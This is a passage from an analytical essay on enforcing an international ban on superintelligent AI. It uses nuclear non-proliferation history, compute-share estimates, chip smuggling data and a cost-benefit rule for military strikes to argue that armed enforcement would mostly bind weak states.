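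- New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
- Countries could put important data centers on the territory of a third country, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement.

The nuclear precedent for these proposals is the IAEA's routine monitoring of sites around the world with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Export controls have a more mixed record, since India and Pakistan both found willing suppliers. AI chips have fewer sources than nuclear technology. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for making those chips. But China is developing its own supply chain, and a foreign-controlled licence cannot disable chips that China makes itself.

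## Whether armed AI enforcement would bind only weak states

Very few states have enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI, and the two leading ones both have nuclear weapons. If the retaliation view is right, a government using force to uphold a ban would bomb other states but not those two.

### Who could build a forbidden system

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American lead is growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but many are weaker models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031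 China will own about 15% of the world's computing power, Europe 5%, and all other countries outside the United States 11%, leaving the United States with 69%.

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close despite this. American companies have built every leading model on Epoch AI's index of model ability since 2023, but up to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the gap might reach nine months. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb.

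Many more states could break a legal limit than could build superintelligence. The treaty drafted by the MIRI team in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model released that August, took about 3.6 times that much computation to train. A thousand H100 chips could do that amount in six weeks, although their owner would also need data and skilled engineers.

For the purposes of enforcement, states fall into four groups:

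- The United States and China have nuclear weapons and most of the compute.
- Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but far less compute.
- Malaysia, Japan, Australia and others have no nuclear weapons but host or plan large data centers, which foreign companies often own.
- The remaining states have neither nuclear weapons nor much compute.

Members of the third group may have little control over the chips on their soil. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which operate in many countries, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show that ownership and location can differ widely. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but activity in Switzerland to only one. They link Vietnamese companies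 to one position and activity in Vietnam to four. They caution that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

### The decision rule applied to four states

Suppose the United States has accepted a ban and is considering a strike on a site that breaks it. Under the attack rule p × B > C + r × L, it should attack if B, the value of the delay, exceeds (C + r × L) / p. The numbers in this table are invented.

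| Target | Chance of success (p) | Direct cost (C) | Expected retaliation (r × L) | Delay must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30% | 50 | 0.3 × 2,000 = 600 | 2,167 |
| Russia | 50% | 20 | 0.2 × 2,000 = 400 | 840 |
| Malaysia | 80% | 20 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 31 |
| Bolivia | 40% | 10 | 0.02 × 50 = 1 | 28 |

The chance of success is low in China because it has many sites, and fairly low in Bolivia because a small hidden cluster is hard to find. If Washington valued the delay at 100 units in every case, it would bomb Malaysia and Bolivia but not the two nuclear powers. It would attack China as well only if it valued delaying a Chinese project nearly 22 times as much.

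In practice it might attack neither of the weaker states. A small cluster in Bolivia is unlikely to produce superintelligence, so B may be close to zero there. If the Malaysian site belonged to an American company, the US government could order it to stop.

If China were the enforcer, Malaysia would get some protection from hosting American companies' data centers, because bombing one could bring American retaliation. But foreign ownership can also attract attacks. Brookings warns that adversaries may target data centers to hurt a rival, as Iran did with Amazon's.

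### Why enforcement would probably be selective

The United States and China have received about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and the other nuclear powers have some of the rest. An enforcer that attacked only states without nuclear weapons would therefore leave at least four fifths of the world's AI compute untouched. The states it could bomb most easily are also the least likely to build the AI systems it wants to prevent.

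The proposed institutions would make enforcement even more uneven. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, and both also have vetoes in the UN Security Council. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, an analysis by two legal scholars, finds that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack that would justify self-defence. By the same reasoning, a Malaysian project would not count either. An enforcer would therefore usually need the Security Council's permission to use force, which it could get only against a state that no permanent member wanted to protect.

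Strong and weak states would also face different pressures before anyone used force. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement among NATO's members and China. He expects the great powers to comply mainly because breaking the agreement would damage their reputations, unless the parties can switch off one another's chips. He also expects the parties to press the remaining states to join.

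*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose that a club of advanced states control the supply of chips, much as governments control the supply of uranium and plutonium. Critics say such clubs would divide the world into ranks, a complaint also made about the nuclear rules. One of the reviewed works cites the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could make the same objection to a limit on AI that took effect while the United States was ahead.

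Some American critics think a treaty would be unfair to the United States rather than to weak states. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts would hold American companies to any treaty while China cheated, as Germany did after the First World War and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They think inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same model can both write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack.

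This objection is stronger for small training runs and software research than for the largest data centers, which outsiders already count. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 60 by July 2026, three of them in China. A trial in which inspectors looked for training runs that the host had hidden would show how much China could conceal. Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy, for Washington to deny chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, is also selective by design, though it doesn't involve bombing.

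### If the danger is extinction

Supporters of a ban reply that B is far too low in these calculations for a project that could kill everyone. If Washington valued the delay at 3,000 units in every case, it would attack all four states in the table.

Such a threat is meant to make an attack unnecessary, but it works only if the target believes it. Suppose China expected to gain 300 units if it finished its project in peace and to lose 2,000 if the United States attacked. It would stop only if it put the chance of an attack above 13% (300 / 2,300), so even a doubtful threat might work. But a government that thinks its AI is safe will find it hard to believe that another country would risk nuclear war over it.

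Delaney examines the reverse case, in which China threatens an American project. Delaney puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If China did expect that, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down. The combined probability is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a threat can fail at several points even when the danger seems great.

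One difficulty is the lack of a clear line, since the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. It could show it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage and then escalating, but that would give the United States time to move its chips underground or spread them out.

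Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason than China to try armed AI enforcement, because it cannot hope to compete in AI. A nuclear-armed state with little compute could be a dangerous enforcer, even though it is a poor target for enforcement.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. The question is therefore how seriously governments take the danger. The best evidence of serious concern would be a government halting its own leading AI projects at great expense, which neither Washington nor Beijing has done. War plans and intelligence priorities would also be informative. The nuclear record gives little reason to expect that fear of the danger would lead governments to use force against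 strong states as well as weak ones, since no country has ever attacked a nuclear power to disarm it.

### If the great powers restrain themselves

A different reply is that force against China or the United States would be unnecessary if both had good reason to obey the ban. Each might comply because it feared losing control of its own AI systems, or because it wanted the other to comply. They could then enforce the ban together against everyone else.

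This would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, since the great powers would give up what they denied to others. Even on this reply, though, only the weaker states would face attack. The United States could respond to Chinese cheating by resuming its own work or imposing sanctions, but both countries could bomb Malaysia if it cheated.

The history of the NPT gives some support to the idea of shared interests. According to one work in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons and both wanted to keep them from spreading further. A comparable agreement on AI is unlikely, according to the same work, until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance would look like.

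Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that inspection would also be difficult because military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would use watermarks or separate hardware to make military systems recognizable. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. The plan could reduce suspicion, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, so it could replace only part of a ban.

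Joint enforcement also depends on the great powers agreeing about the target. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev would not even discuss acting with Washington against China's nuclear program, and China later shielded North Korea from sanctions. The argument that armed AI enforcement would bind powerful states too would look much stronger if, well before any bombing, American and Chinese inspectors found a violation at a site in one of their own countries and its government shut the project down. It would look weaker if the two countries began by punishing a small state.

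### If controlling chips is enough

The most practical reply is that an enforcer can withhold chips even from strong states, since so few companies make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI also finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply disruptions.

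Export controls, like sanctions, carry little risk of nuclear retaliation, so they can restrain a country that nobody dares to bomb. This differs from the nuclear cases, in which determined states found other suppliers or did without them.

But smugglers get around the controls. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI traced how chips left legal supply chains and separately studied their resale inside China, and the two sets of results overlapped substantially. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* identifies one likely route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to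 China.

These losses matter more under a strict ban than in a race. The United States can stay ahead of China even if hundreds of thousands of chips are smuggled. Under the MIRI draft, one in every 660 smuggled chips would be enough to exceed the training limit in under two weeks. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains that American officials are interested in checking chips' locations remotely. A sustained fall in smuggling after such checks began would be good evidence that supply controls could replace force, while rapid growth in Huawei's output would be evidence that they could not.

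Supply controls would also be selective, though they would depend more on alliances than on fear of retaliation. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, could in principle cut off supplies to the United States. Neither is likely to, because Taiwan depends on American protection against China and the Netherlands is a NATO member. Still, losing access to chips would harm a country much less than an attack that destroyed a city.

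### Where the nuclear comparison breaks

The nuclear rules have failed several times without disaster. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all got the bomb, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban on building one would have to work every time. Suppose ten states or companies were able to build one, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so despite the ban. The chance of getting through ten years without a breach would be 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰).

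On this assumption, a ban that binds only weak states would be useless as well as unfair, because the strongest developers could still cause the disaster. People who doubt the assumption can tolerate a few breaches, but they also have much less reason to bomb anyone. Settling this disagreement requires evidence on whether developers can keep control of AI as it becomes more capable, which studies of past wars cannot provide.

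Bombing might also cause a shorter delay than it did in the nuclear cases. The 60 or so giant data centers in Liang's report account for only about 27% of the world's AI compute, so destroying all of them would leave nearly three quarters of it intact. Chips are also easier to replace than a reactor. Global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If a country's stock were growing at that rate and an attack destroyed 90% of it, new chips would make up the loss in about six and a half months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate recovery would take about eight months.

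Both figures assume that the factories keep supplying the country and that it has somewhere to install the chips. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a leading data center so far took about four months, though the quickest schedule for a one-gigawatt center is 12 months. In 1964, American officials thought a raid on China's nuclear plants would set its nuclear program back four or five years. An attacker could cause a longer delay by bombing the chip factories, but most of them are in Taiwan, and losing them would cripple the attacker's own AI industry too.

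It is unclear whether any level of AI would protect a country as nuclear weapons do. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI would not let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or block every missile. The enemy could use decoys, keep its command systems off computer networks and find other ways to deliver the weapons. If Fearon is right, AGI would not free the United States to attack China, and a country with AGI but no nuclear weapons would not automatically have an equivalent deterrent. It might use AI to develop biological or other weapons that would deter an attack, since Fearon expects AI to make such weapons easier to build.

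Delaney takes more seriously the possibility that a large lead would let one country dominate the rest. On this account, a country's safety would depend on the size of the lead, so crossing a threshold once would not be enough. Unlike a state with a bomb, which stays protected when its enemy builds a better one, a state with AGI might be exposed again within months if its rival pulled ahead.

Governments might rush to build AI anyway if they believed it would protect them. The nuclear record suggests that rushing is most tempting when a government expects to finish before anyone attacks, and data centers take months to build, while bomb programs took years. Specialists disagree about whether speed would make war more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage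 replies that racing leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Records of governments changing their military plans because of a rival's AI would show whether leaders had begun to treat it as a deterrent, but so far the evidence is mainly theoretical argument.

A finished AI model is also much easier to move than a bomb. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and no air strike can destroy every copy. Some companies let anyone download their models' weights, and Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. A strike on North Korea similarly stopped being an option once the country could move its plutonium out of Yongbyon, but it still had only enough for a few bombs. An enforcer would therefore have to act before training finished,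 and the projects most likely to finish first are in the United States and China.

A company in one country can train a model on rented chips that are located in a second country and owned by a company from a third. Bombing the data center would punish the host country, which may have known nothing about the work. The chips' owner can cut off the customer without violence, if it notices what the customer is doing. Cloud companies could test whether they would notice by having staff try to disguise a large training run as ordinary business.

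### Whether giving up AI would repeat Libya's mistake

A state that gave up advanced AI while its rivals kept theirs would have reason to fear Libya's fate. Like Libya, it would be giving up only the possibility of future protection. But its rivals' advantage could grow much faster than NATO's advantage over Libya did.

China would be safer than Libya was, because it would keep its nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks those weapons would protect it even from a country with AGI. States without nuclear weapons would have to rely on allies, as they do now.

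Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise the United States could make before gaining a decisive lead that would bind it afterwards, when other countries could no longer put pressure on it. One possible exception, Delaney writes, is that the United States could require its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. But the United States might not want to constrain itself so tightly, and other governments would need a way to confirm that the rule was in place.

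A ban that applied to everyone would be a better guarantee, because no member would gain the advantage the others feared. It would have to include inspections of the strongest members. Shared control over chips, such as the mutual off-switches the MIRI team describes, would protect a weak state only if it held one of the switches. Sharing the benefits of permitted AI, an idea from one plan in Hatz's review, would make an agreement more attractive, but a government that depends on foreigners for its AI can lose access in a dispute.

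Much would depend on how quickly a state could leave the agreement. Finke recommends letting members leave on four months' notice, so they can stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The MIRI draft would require 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters before a state could leave. A short notice period would reassure a government that feared Libya's fate, but it would also let a government planning to break the ban leave legally and start building. Exercises could test whether any notice period would meet both concerns by comparing how fast a departing state could rebuild with how fast its rivals could discover the work and respond.
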